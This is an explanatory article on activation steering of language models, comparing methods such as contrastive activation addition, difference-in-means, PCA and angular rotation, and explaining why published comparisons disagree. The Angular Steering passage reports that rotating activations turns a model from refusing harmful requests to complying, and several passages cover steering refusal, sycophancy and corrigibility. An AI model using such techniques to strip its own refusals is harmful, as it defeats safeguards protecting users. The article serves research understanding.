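# Activation steering methods and how to compare them fairly

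## What activation steering is and why its results are hard to compare

Activation steering is a family of techniques for controlling a large language model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. In the simplest version, an experimenter adds the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one point in the network during generation. A well-chosen vector can make the model refuse more requests or turn every conversation to weddings.

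Activation steering is also called activation engineering or representation engineering. Representation engineering is the broader term. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) includes methods that change the model's weights. The survey drew on more than 130 papers and noted that over 100 had appeared within a single year.

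Steering is an alternative to two more familiar ways of controlling a model, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means writing instructions or worked examples into the text the model receives. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, which changes its weights. Steering is attractive because it often needs little data and lets an operator turn the effect up, down or off for each request.

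### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers, networks that generate text one piece at a time. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, divides the process into five steps. A tokenizer cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses information from the tokens so far to compute an update for every token. A final step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The program then picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

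Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be drawn.

Steering happens in the third step. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. Each token therefore has one running vector, called the residual stream, which starts at the lookup table and collects an addition from every layer. An activation is the vector the model has computed for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 Meta model used in much of the early steering work, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. A text of 100 tokens thus yields 3,200 residual-stream activations, or about 13 million numbers.

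### Adding a vector

The basic operation fits on one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. The arrow means that the sum replaces the old h. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) write the operation this way in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. Other authors use a different letter for α, or call it a coefficient, multiplier or factor.

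Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose h = (4, 4, 2) and v = (1, −2, 2).

- At α = 0.5, the new activation is (4 + 0.5, 4 − 1, 2 + 1) = (4.5, 3, 3).
- At α = 3, it is (4 + 3, 4 − 6, 2 + 6) = (7, −2, 8).

The original h has length 6 and v has length 3. The weaker setting adds a vector a quarter as long as h, so most of what the model had computed is still there. The stronger setting adds a vector one and a half times as long as h, so the result points mostly in the direction of v. A negative α shifts h in the opposite direction. All later layers compute from the altered vector, so a single addition can change whole sentences. Braun suggests that a large shift may also produce incoherent text by giving the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

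α means little by itself, because doubling v and halving α gives exactly the same intervention. "Strength 2" in two papers can therefore refer to interventions of very different sizes. The formula also doesn't specify the layer or tokens at which the vector is added.

### From one sentence to hundreds of pairs

The phrase "steering vectors" goes back at least to Subramani, Suresh and Peters's *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They tried to make a frozen 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, reproduce chosen sentences exactly. For each sentence, they added a random vector to the model's activations and adjusted it by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train networks, until the sentence became as probable as possible. Vectors added in layer six or seven of the model's twelve recovered the sentences almost perfectly,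 scoring above 99 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a maximum of 100. Vectors added at the embedding lookup table, before the first layer, scored 34, and those added just before the output step scored below 7.

A vector that yields one sentence gives little control over behaviour. A second experiment, on restaurant reviews, was closer to later practice. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added multiples of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" was unchanged at strengths 0.5 and 1, but "very bland" became "very tasty" at 1.5 and 2. Steering in the opposite direction left "the taste is excellent!" unchanged up to strength 1, turned it into repetitive text about bitterness at 1.5, and produced "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Testing these two sentences only at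 strength 1 would have suggested that the method has no effect.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed steering vectors without gradient descent or other training. Their method, activation addition, runs the model once on each of two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then scales the difference and adds it to the activations of a new prompt. When they added the love-minus-hate vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. They report that they tried various pairs until the effect worked, and that they found most of their example pairs in minutes.

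A contrastive pair is two texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", that differ in whether they show the target behaviour and, ideally, in nothing else. The second condition is hard to meet. Braun gives a free-form pair for sentiment in which one speaker is happy because it is sunny and the other is not happy because it is raining. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's captures the difference in mood, but presumably also some of the difference in weather. A multiple-choice pair is better controlled because its two texts are identical up to the last letter. Braun's example asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, then appends the letter for the impatient answer to one copy and the letter for the patient answer to the other.

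In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of this second kind. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), computes a steering vector by taking the difference between the two sides' activations at the answer letter and averaging it over many pairs, so that quirks of individual questions tend to cancel. They used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction by humans). During generation, they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

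On 50 questions not used to build the vector, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The same procedure barely worked for sycophancy, where adding the vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it. CAA still became a standard reference point, and many later papers propose methods meant to outperform it.

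### Two teams, opposite rankings

It is harder than it looks to establish whether a new method beats an old one. For example, two teams might try to make the same model more sycophantic and test the same two methods. One is difference-in-means, the subtraction of averages that CAA uses. The other is a learned intervention, an edit to the activations with parameters trained by gradient descent. The first team might find that difference-in-means works clearly better, while the second finds the opposite.

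| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10 contrastive pairs | 500 contrastive pairs |
| Strength | α = 1 for both methods | best of ten values, chosen per method |
| Decoding | greedy | sampling at temperature 1 |
| Scoring | share of sycophantic letters on A/B questions | LLM judge, 0 to 10, on free-form answers |
| Difference-in-means | **68%** | 4.1 |
| Learned intervention | 59% | **6.3** |

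(An LLM judge is a language model that scores text against written criteria.)

Any of the four differences could have reversed the order, even though neither team made a mistake. Ten pairs may be enough for a usable average but far too few to train an intervention with thousands of parameters. A strength of 1 may suit one method but be too weak for the other. Greedy decoding hides any shift too small to change the most probable token, while sampling reveals it, along with any damage to the less probable tokens. A model can also change its answers on a multiple-choice quiz without flattering anyone in conversation. Two settings for each of four choices make sixteen possible experiments. The teams have run only two, which differ in all four choices, so their results cannot show which choice was responsible.

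A similar case appears in published work. Turner and colleagues compared activation addition with rival methods for reducing toxic text, and took several of the rivals' numbers from an earlier paper. They report that they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 30% of the probability and penalised repetition, whereas the earlier numbers came from unrestricted sampling with no penalty. They also used a different model to score fluency, because the provider had discontinued the old one. On that score, where lower is better, activation addition got 13.8 and two versions of a rival called PREADD got 51.7 and 56.6. Sampling only from likely tokens makes text more predictable even without steering, so some of that gap may have nothing to do with steering.

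*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) attributes the field's inconsistent findings to the lack of a standard evaluation procedure. CAA did worse under the paper's proposed procedure than earlier reports had suggested.

### The choices behind a result

The first thing to check in a comparison is how many examples each method received. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models from Google. On the larger model, difference-in-means kept a relatively large part of its full effect with only a few examples, while several learned interventions needed many more to approach their full effect. The gap between two methods therefore depends on how many examples a team supplies.

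Results also depend on the operating point, which is the layer and strength at which a team evaluates a method. Yang and colleagues found that stronger steering generally produced both more of the target behaviour and more unwanted change, so the same method can look powerful or gentle depending on the strength its evaluators chose.

Decoding and scoring still vary between papers written within weeks of each other. Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used greedy decoding. Rating answers on a scale can also miss effects that direct comparison detects. In the latter paper, judges who compared steered and unsteered answers side by side detected shifts in expressed values, with win rates of 55 to 65%, while scores from 0 to 10 showed almost no relation to steering strength.

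Gao and colleagues scored the published CAA vectors for Llama 2 on both multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no detectable increase in refusals in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector produced no gain on multiple-choice questions but a clear one in open-ended answers. A reader who saw only one kind of score would misjudge how both vectors performed on the other.

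Changing the judge may affect a comparison less than changing what the judge has to decide. *MetaSteer* (2026) had three LLM judges from different companies score the same steered outputs. Some judges gave higher scores than others, but the ranking of methods stayed stable.

Measuring side effects, meaning any changes other than the intended one, can change which method does best, even when everything else in the comparison is the same. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a learned intervention called A-PSR beat prompting on the measures of AxBench, a widely used 2025 benchmark that scores the target concept, relevance and fluency. When they also measured effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias, no steering method achieved a stronger effect than their main prompting baseline without more collateral damage.

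Results also depend on the baselines, the alternatives a method has to beat. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully optimised either the prompts or the fine-tuning they compared with CAA, and the quality of such baselines is still in dispute. Wehner and colleagues pooled comparisons from individual papers and concluded in 2025 that representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. The 2026 result from Yang and colleagues suggests the opposite. It covers only two fairly small models but uses a single protocol, whereas the survey combines results from papers that each used their own examples, strengths, scores and prompts.

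## How steering methods are classified

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a catalogue of steering methods with 33 entries, as part of an evaluation suite called SteerScope. Researchers have proposed sorting such methods by which part of the model changes, how a method finds its steering vector, or how much training it needs. Methods grouped together in one classification may have used very different amounts of data and computation, which matters when comparing them.

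### What the operator changes

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026) describes an IBM toolkit that sorts steering methods by the part of the system each one controls. In the paper's notation, p_θ is a model with weights θ, and x is the prompt.

| Control | Notation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | p_θ(σ(x)) | The prompt | Adding worked examples |
| Structural | p_θ′(x) | The weights or architecture | Fine-tuning |
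| State | p_θ^h(x) | Activations or attention during a run | CAA |
| Output | d(p_θ)(x) | The way the program chooses tokens | Search guided by a reward score |

Miehling and colleagues at IBM use "steering" for all four kinds of control. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, use it only for edits to activations, and treat steering as one form of model adaptation alongside prompting and fine-tuning. The claim that steering beats fine-tuning makes sense under their definition but not under IBM's, which counts fine-tuning as a kind of steering.

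Ostermann and colleagues rate each form of adaptation on eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability (whether several adaptations work together), usability and reversibility. They divide steering methods into three families. Difference-based methods subtract activations, and optimisation-based methods train an edit. Dictionary-based methods use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features, each with its own direction.

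| | Difference-based | Optimisation-based | Dictionary-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Generalisation | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Compute and data efficiency | Good | Mixed | Poor |
| Specificity and reversibility | Good | Good | Good |
| Composability and usability | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

A "mixed" rating can also mean that researchers have barely studied the criterion. Ostermann and colleagues based the ratings on earlier papers rather than new experiments, and call them indicative. The rating for specificity, which means changing the target behaviour and little else, seems too high given the side effects that Yang and colleagues measured a few months later.

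### How a method finds and applies a direction

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) splits a method into two steps, reading a concept from the activations and then using what was found to control the model. Wehner and colleagues count the choice made between these steps as a separate stage, for a total of three.

1. Identification finds out how the model represents a concept, such as honesty.
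2. Operationalisation expresses the result as a mathematical object, called a concept operator. This is usually a vector but can be a matrix, or a matrix and a vector together.
3. Control uses the operator to change the model's activations or weights. With a vector, the method might add it to the activations or remove whatever part of them already points in its direction.

Wehner and colleagues distinguish three ways of carrying out the first stage. Input reading runs the model on texts related to the concept and computes an operator from the activations. Output optimisation scores what the model produces and adjusts the operator until the score improves. Unsupervised feature learning, the approach used with SAEs, first extracts a large set of features and then looks for one that matches the concept.

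The stages can combine in unexpected ways. A 2023 method called LoRRA finds its direction by input reading, using prompts that tell the model to show or avoid a trait. It then trains a LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute to learn small additions to the weight matrices, so that the model produces the shifted activations by itself. Wehner and colleagues count LoRRA as representation engineering, but under IBM's definitions it would be a structural control, in the same class as ordinary fine-tuning.

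Miehling and colleagues further divide activation steering into four replaceable parts. An estimator computes the direction, a selector sets where to intervene, a transform makes the edit, and a gate determines at each step whether the edit is applied. In their toolkit, activation addition and CAA both add a scaled vector and keep the gate always open. They differ in the estimator, since activation addition uses one pair of prompts and CAA uses many. Activation addition also injects its vectors only when the model first processes the prompt. To find out why CAA does better, an experimenter could swap one part at a time.

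Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, take another approach and sort methods by the internal object they act on.

### How a method learns

Yang and colleagues group the methods in their catalogue by what they train, if anything. Optimisation-free methods compute a direction from activations or take one from an existing SAE. Directly optimised methods train a separate edit for each concept. Hypernetwork-based methods train one auxiliary network that produces edits for many concepts. HyperSteer, for example, generates a steering vector from an ordinary-language description of the target.

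Within these families, the catalogue records ten attributes.

| Attribute | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Contrastive data | Derives the vector from positive and negative examples |
| Scaling | Multiplies selected activation values |
| Linear change | Steers along a single direction |
| Subspace change | Steers within a space of several dimensions |
| Geodesic | Rotates the activation along a curved path |
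| Latent space | Makes the edit in a transformed space |
| Adaptive strength | Adjusts the edit's strength to the current activation |
| Multi-step dynamics | Applies several updates in sequence |
| SAE-based | Selects or builds the direction with an SAE |
| Shared module | Trains one reusable tool for many concepts |

Most of the attributes describe the geometry of the edit and give little indication of how much computation it needs. For example, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1, a 2025 method that trains an edit along a single direction, both use contrastive data and a linear change, and neither has adaptive strength or a shared module. They differ mainly in family, the attribute that shows that only ReFT-r1 needs training.

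In *COLD-Steer*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) classify steering methods mainly by their training signal. Methods in their contrastive class, which includes CAA, learn from activations alone. They need no training and few examples. Methods in their parameter-tuning class use gradient descent to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. Sharma and Trivedi say that doing this well takes hundreds of examples. They also distinguish contrastive pairs from positive-only data. Their own method is the only one in their comparison that uses a gradient signal, needs no training and needs few examples, so the classification is partly an argument for their method.

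One of their results makes the distinction between the two classes less clear. If the loss is the negative squared distance between the positive and negative activations, a gradient descent step moves an activation along the positive-minus-negative difference. Averaging this step over all pairs gives difference-in-means, up to scale. So mathematically, even an "optimisation-free" method takes a gradient step. But this loss depends only on activations, so it doesn't measure whether the resulting vector makes the model write what the experimenter wants.

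### Steering as a change to the weights

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, argue that steering, LoRA and fine-tuning are all versions of one operation. A linear layer, the basic building block of a transformer, multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. Xu and colleagues write every intervention as a change to these two quantities:

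output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The intervention adds m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb to the layer's output, where the multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength, as α does in steering. Fine-tuning can change both W and b, while a steering vector changes only b. LoRA changes W but restricts ΔW to the product of two thin matrices.

The forms differ greatly in size. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains 65,536 at rank 8, meaning its thin matrices are eight numbers wide, and a steering vector has 4,096.

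Steering vectors and rank-one LoRAs also differ in whether their edits depend on the input. A steering vector that adds (2, 1) to a layer's output does so for every input. A rank-one LoRA can add (2, 1) for the input (1, 0), three times as much for (3, 0), and nothing for (0, 5). The LoRA's edits all lie along one line, but the input determines their size.

Adding a steering vector to a linear layer's output is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, but most weight changes are not equivalent to adding a steering vector. The equivalence also requires the vector to act on every token. CAA adds its vector only after the user's prompt, whereas a changed bias would affect the prompt too. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that small weight updates correspond approximately to activation edits, though the approximation may fail for large updates. In that paper, training both kinds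 of edit together worked better than training either alone, which suggests that they are not interchangeable in practice.

Xu and colleagues used their framework to compare how the three forms respond to changes in steering strength. For each prompt, they took one answer that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. They measured preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They measured utility as the log-odds of the answers' combined probability P, log(P/(1 − P)), which is meant to capture whether the model can still produce a sensible answer.

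Suppose the two answers start with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. Preference is log 3, or about 1.1, and utility is log(0.04/0.96), or about −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference doubles to 2.2 but utility drops to −4.6.

All three forms produced similarly shaped curves on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Preference rose roughly linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on either side. The utility measure wrongly counts a good answer as a failure if it is worded differently.

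The same paper varies the form of the edit and the training signal separately, which few others do. The table gives accuracy on a personality test, where the unsteered models scored 50%, and a score from 0 to 2 that combines concept, instruction-following and fluency on ten AxBench concepts.

| Edit | How Xu and colleagues obtained it | Gemma accuracy | Gemma score | Qwen accuracy | Qwen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
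| Vector | Difference-in-means | 53% | 1.06 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Vector | Gradient descent | 97% | 1.45 | 97% | 1.58 |
| LoRA | Gradient descent | 100% | 1.52 | 99% | 1.32 |
| Local weights | Gradient descent | 100% | 1.45 | 97% | 1.13 |

The three trained edits in the table used the same standard fine-tuning loss. Training the vector changed accuracy far more than replacing it with a weight change did. On Qwen, the trained vector had the best combined score. The gap between the untrained and trained vectors was smaller on a power-seeking test scored from 0 to 4, where difference-in-means reached 2.95 on Gemma and the trained vector reached 3.30. These few tasks suggest that classifying methods as trained or untrained may be more informative than classifying them as steering or fine-tuning.

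### Three methods in six schemes

The next table classifies difference-in-means, ReFT-r1 and adding an SAE feature's direction under each scheme. Where a paper doesn't discuss a method, the entry follows from the paper's definitions.

| Scheme | Difference-in-means | ReFT-r1 | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miehling and colleagues | State control | State control | State control |
| Ostermann and colleagues | Difference-based | Optimisation-based | Dictionary-based |
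| Wehner and colleagues | Input reading | Output optimisation | Unsupervised feature learning |
| Yang and colleagues | Optimisation-free | Directly optimised | Optimisation-free |
| Sharma and Trivedi | Contrastive | Parameter tuning | No category |
| Xu and colleagues | Change to b | Change to b | Change to b |

SAE features are the hardest to classify. Yang and colleagues call them optimisation-free because using a direction from a trained SAE takes no further training. Ostermann and colleagues rate the same family poor on both compute and data efficiency, which makes sense only if they count the compute and data used to train the SAE. Yang and colleagues also don't list SAE features as a shared module, although a single SAE supplies directions for many concepts.

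Researchers also classify linear probes differently. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell positive activations from negative ones, and its weights can serve as a steering vector. Wehner and colleagues class probes as input reading because the information comes from activations, while Yang and colleagues class them as directly optimised methods because finding the weights requires training. However, that training optimises the weights for recognising a concept, not for making the model express it.

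The schemes also disagree on what it means for an edit to adapt to its input. LoReFT, a 2024 method related to ReFT-r1, computes its edit from the current activation, so different inputs receive different changes. Yet Yang and colleagues don't list it as having adaptive strength, an attribute they give to methods that adjust or gate the strength itself.

### Which distinctions matter for a fair comparison

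Four properties affect what a method can do with the resources an experimenter gives it, and no single scheme records them all.

Steering methods differ first in whether they need labels. Difference-in-means requires examples marked as positive or negative. SAEs train without labels, but finding the right feature may require them. For example, in one of the two SAE baselines that Yang and colleagues tested, the experimenter uses labelled data to pick the feature that best separates positive from negative examples. Other methods learn only from positive examples, so given 72 contrastive pairs, they use 72 texts, while difference-in-means uses all 144.

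Gradients provide more information but require more computation. By Sharma and Trivedi's accounting, a contrastive method with 100 pairs takes 200 forward passes through the model. Ten rounds of training on the same pairs take 1,000 backward passes, which compute the gradients and require more computation than forward passes. Trained methods also have more settings to tune, such as the learning rate and the number of rounds. If a trained vector beats difference-in-means, the cause may be the extra computation and tuning rather than a better form of edit.

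Steering methods can apply a fixed edit or one that depends on the input. A fixed vector shifts every token by the same amount, whereas the learned intervention A-PSR varies the shift from token to token, so using the same strength setting α for both doesn't make their edits equally strong. An input-dependent method may also steer less where steering is unnecessary, but this advantage appears only if the test includes inputs that don't need steering.

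When a method trains on many concepts together, the number of examples per concept understates how much data it can use for each one. The SteerScope training data has 72 pairs for each of 500 concepts. Difference-in-means builds a concept's vector from that concept's 72 pairs, while a hypernetwork trained on the full set can draw on all 36,000, including pairs for closely related concepts. A hypernetwork may also be able to steer toward a concept outside its training data from a description alone, whereas difference-in-means needs examples of that concept. Testing this ability requires new prompts and concepts left out of training entirely.

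## Directions computed from activations without training

The steering methods that use the least compute calculate a direction from recorded activations. They don't run gradient descent through the language model, although a few train a small classifier on its activations. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes difference-in-means as the most established way to build a steering vector. Most of the other methods change one step of difference-in-means.

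### Difference-in-means

The method has four steps.

1. Run the model on every positive and negative text and record one activation from each, at the same layer. CAA records it at the answer letter. Other papers use the last token of the prompt or an average over all its tokens.
2. Average the positive activations and, separately, the negative ones.
3. Subtract the negative average from the positive average to get the steering vector v.
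4. During generation, add αv at that layer.

Some papers scale v to length 1 after the third step, so that α alone sets the size of the edit.

Suppose activations have only two numbers. The first tracks refusal, and the second tracks topic, with low values for cooking and high values for law. Four contrastive pairs give these activations, where h⁻ is the negative side of a pair and h⁺ the positive side:

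| Pair | h⁻ | h⁺ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 4) | (3, 3) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 8) | (3, 9) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 12) | (2, 11) | (1, −1) |
| Average | (0.5, 6) | (2.5, 6) | (2, 0) |

Subtracting one class average from the other gives v = (2, 0), which is also the average of the four pairs' differences. Braun notes that the two calculations are equivalent, so shuffling the pairs would not change the vector.

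Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this vector is the best one in a specific sense. If an experimenter adds the same v to every negative activation, the average difference minimises the squared distance to the matching positive activations. To see why, write dᵢ for the difference in pair i, d̄ for the average difference and N for the number of pairs. Then

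Σ‖h⁻ᵢ + v − h⁺ᵢ‖² = Σ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + N‖v − d̄‖²

The expansion has no cross-term because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = d̄. In the example, the total is 6 for v = (2, 0), 10 for v = (3, 0) and 22 with no steering.

The proof concerns activations, not behaviour, and covers only the move from negative to positive, but an operator usually steers every input. On test questions where the unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat already favoured the target answer, Im and Li found that adding the vector lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours they tested, by 34 percentage points for refusal and 53 for survival instinct. The vector still helped overall because its gains on the other questions were larger.

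A second weakness is that the vector includes any other difference between the two classes. In the example, the two texts in each pair share a topic, so the topic cancels. If the positive texts came only from pairs 3 and 4 and the negative texts only from pairs 1 and 2, the averages would be (2.5, 10) and (0.5, 2). The steering vector would be (2, 8), which pushes the model toward law four times as hard as toward refusal.

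*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tests how topic imbalance in the training data affects steering. For ten AxBench concepts, it compares a training set with a natural mix of topics to one of equal size in which about 90% of examples come from a single topic group. A variant of difference-in-means, which subtracts the mean of all class means instead of the mean of one negative class, scored 0.565 on the natural mix and 0.306 on the skewed set, on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the planted topic direction from the skewed vector raised its score to 0.583. The paper's own method, which removes directions along which other concepts vary a lot, scored 0.543 on the skewed set without using topic labels.

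### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from a set of vectors, so that only their spread matters, and then finds the direction along which they vary most. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) applies PCA to positive examples only and uses the top component as the steering vector.

In the example, the positive activations average (2.5, 6). Subtracting this average leaves (−0.5, −5), (0.5, −3), (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, 5). The variance is 0.25 along the refusal axis and 17 along the topic axis, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the top principal component is (0, 1). Steering with it would change the topic but not refusal, even though all four texts show refusal.

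A principal component also has no natural sign, since (0, 1) and (0, −1) describe the same line. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, flips the component if the negative examples score higher along it than the positive ones. Here both classes average 6 along the topic axis, so the rule doesn't determine the sign.

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) is meant to recover the behaviour by using differences between activations. As Wu and colleagues implement it, LAT divides the activations of both classes into random pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, scales every difference to length 1 and takes the top principal component. The scaling stops a few unusually distant pairs from dominating, but it doesn't remove the topic. For example, if LAT pairs the positive activations (2, 1) and (3, 9), their scaled difference is about (−0.12, −0.99), which is almost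 entirely topic. LAT works best when the texts vary little except in the target behaviour.

Other versions apply PCA to the differences within contrastive pairs. Ordinary PCA first subtracts the average difference, which is the difference-in-means vector. Im and Li point out that if all the differences were identical, no variance would remain and the top component would be undefined. For the four pairs above, the top component after this subtraction is about (0.53, 0.85), closer to topic than to refusal. *EasySteer* also offers a version that centres each pair on its own midpoint. This keeps the average difference, and the top component becomes about (0.99, 0.14). Two programs described as running PCA on contrastive pairs can therefore produce very different vectors from the same data.

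Most published comparisons favour difference-in-means. On two Gemma 2 models, Wu and colleagues report average steering scores of 0.239 out of 2 for difference-in-means, 0.127 for LAT and 0.105 for PCA. They found that running PCA or LAT on only the positive examples, instead of both classes, made no significant difference. In multiple-choice tests by Im and Li, difference-in-means raised the average probability of the refusing answer to 88%, while two PCA methods reached 64% and 65%.

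The comparison by Im and Li isn't quite fair to PCA. They tuned the strength of every method over the same six values, from 0.5 to 3, but scaled the principal components to length 1 and left the difference-in-means vector at its natural length. If that length was well above 1, the PCA methods were never tested with edits of the same size.

Xenos and colleagues found the reverse ranking on AxBench concepts, with PCA scoring 0.49 and CAA 0.41 on Qwen3 8B, and 0.53 and 0.48 on Gemma 2 9B. But their PCA baseline keeps several components instead of one, so the results don't directly contradict those of Wu and colleagues. A paper that reports beating "PCA" needs to specify which texts it used, how it centred their activations and how many components it kept.

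In-context vectors also start from differences between contrastive demonstrations of a task, such as a toxic sentence and a polite version, but the method applies the result at every layer instead of just one. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested in-context vectors against function vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat. Function vectors come from the few attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) with the largest causal effect on a task. In-context vectors did better at changing sentiment and removing toxicity, while function vectors did better at precise tasks such as naming a country's capital.

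Brumley and colleagues tuned the number of demonstrations and the steering strength for in-context vectors but not for function vectors, which have no equivalent strength setting. Even so, in-context vectors built from the same number of demonstrations and applied at the same strength had very different effects depending on which demonstrations were used. Text became repetitive when the strength was too high.

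### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation, and the same vector rotates different tokens' activations by different amounts. For example, adding (2, 0) rotates (0, 2) by 45 degrees but (0, 20) by less than 6. Rotation methods set the angle directly and leave the length unchanged.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within a fixed plane. They compute a difference-in-means direction at two points in every layer, using 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, and choose the direction most similar to all the others as the first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, comes from the top principal component of the whole set of directions, adjusted to be perpendicular to b₁. For a target angle θ, the edit is

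h ← h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

where p is the part of h that lies in the plane. Suppose h = (3, 4, 2) and the plane consists of the first two coordinates. Then p = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. A target of 0 degrees gives (5, 0, 2), 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 2) and 180 degrees gives (−5, 0, 2). The third coordinate and the overall length stay the same.

Vu and Nguyen moved the target around the full circle in steps of 10 degrees, and models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. With the basic version, two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point toward b₁, was more stable. Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that their rule for choosing the plane is a heuristic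 and may not suit other behaviours. Consistent with this, Xenos and colleagues found that angular steering raised an emotion score on Llama 3.1 8B from 16.5 to only 18.1 out of 100, while CAA reached 58.6. But they used the same grid of strengths for every method, which may suit added vectors better than angles.

Spherical steering, a 2026 method, rotates activations directly toward the difference-in-means direction. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), it rotates an activation only if the activation lies closer to the opposite direction by a sufficient margin. This gate makes comparisons harder. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) matched the size of gated rotations on neutral sentences, but on the task itself some directions still received larger edits than difference-in-means did. The paper didn't test a version without the gate, so its results don't separate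 the effects of the rotation and the gate.

The argument for rotation is that an activation's direction encodes concepts and its length does not. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Classifiers given activations scaled to length 1 recognised the concepts about as well as classifiers given the original activations. Classifiers given only the length did little better than chance.

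Length still affected the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. They rotated activations to a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the concept direction (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite), and found that making the activations 20% longer gave lower perplexity than keeping their original length. Modest increases cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. They tried no increase above 20%, so the best value could be higher. One plausible reason that extra length helps is that later layers add their results to the residual stream, and each addition changes a longer vector less.

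### Steering only some inputs

Whether conditional activation steering (CAST), from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), steers a model depends on the kind of input the model has received, whereas a rotation gate depends on whether the activation already shows the behaviour. For example, to make a model refuse legal questions and answer everything else, CAST uses a behaviour vector for refusal and a condition vector for legal questions. It computes the cosine similarity between the activation and the condition vector at one layer, and adds the behaviour vector only if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold.

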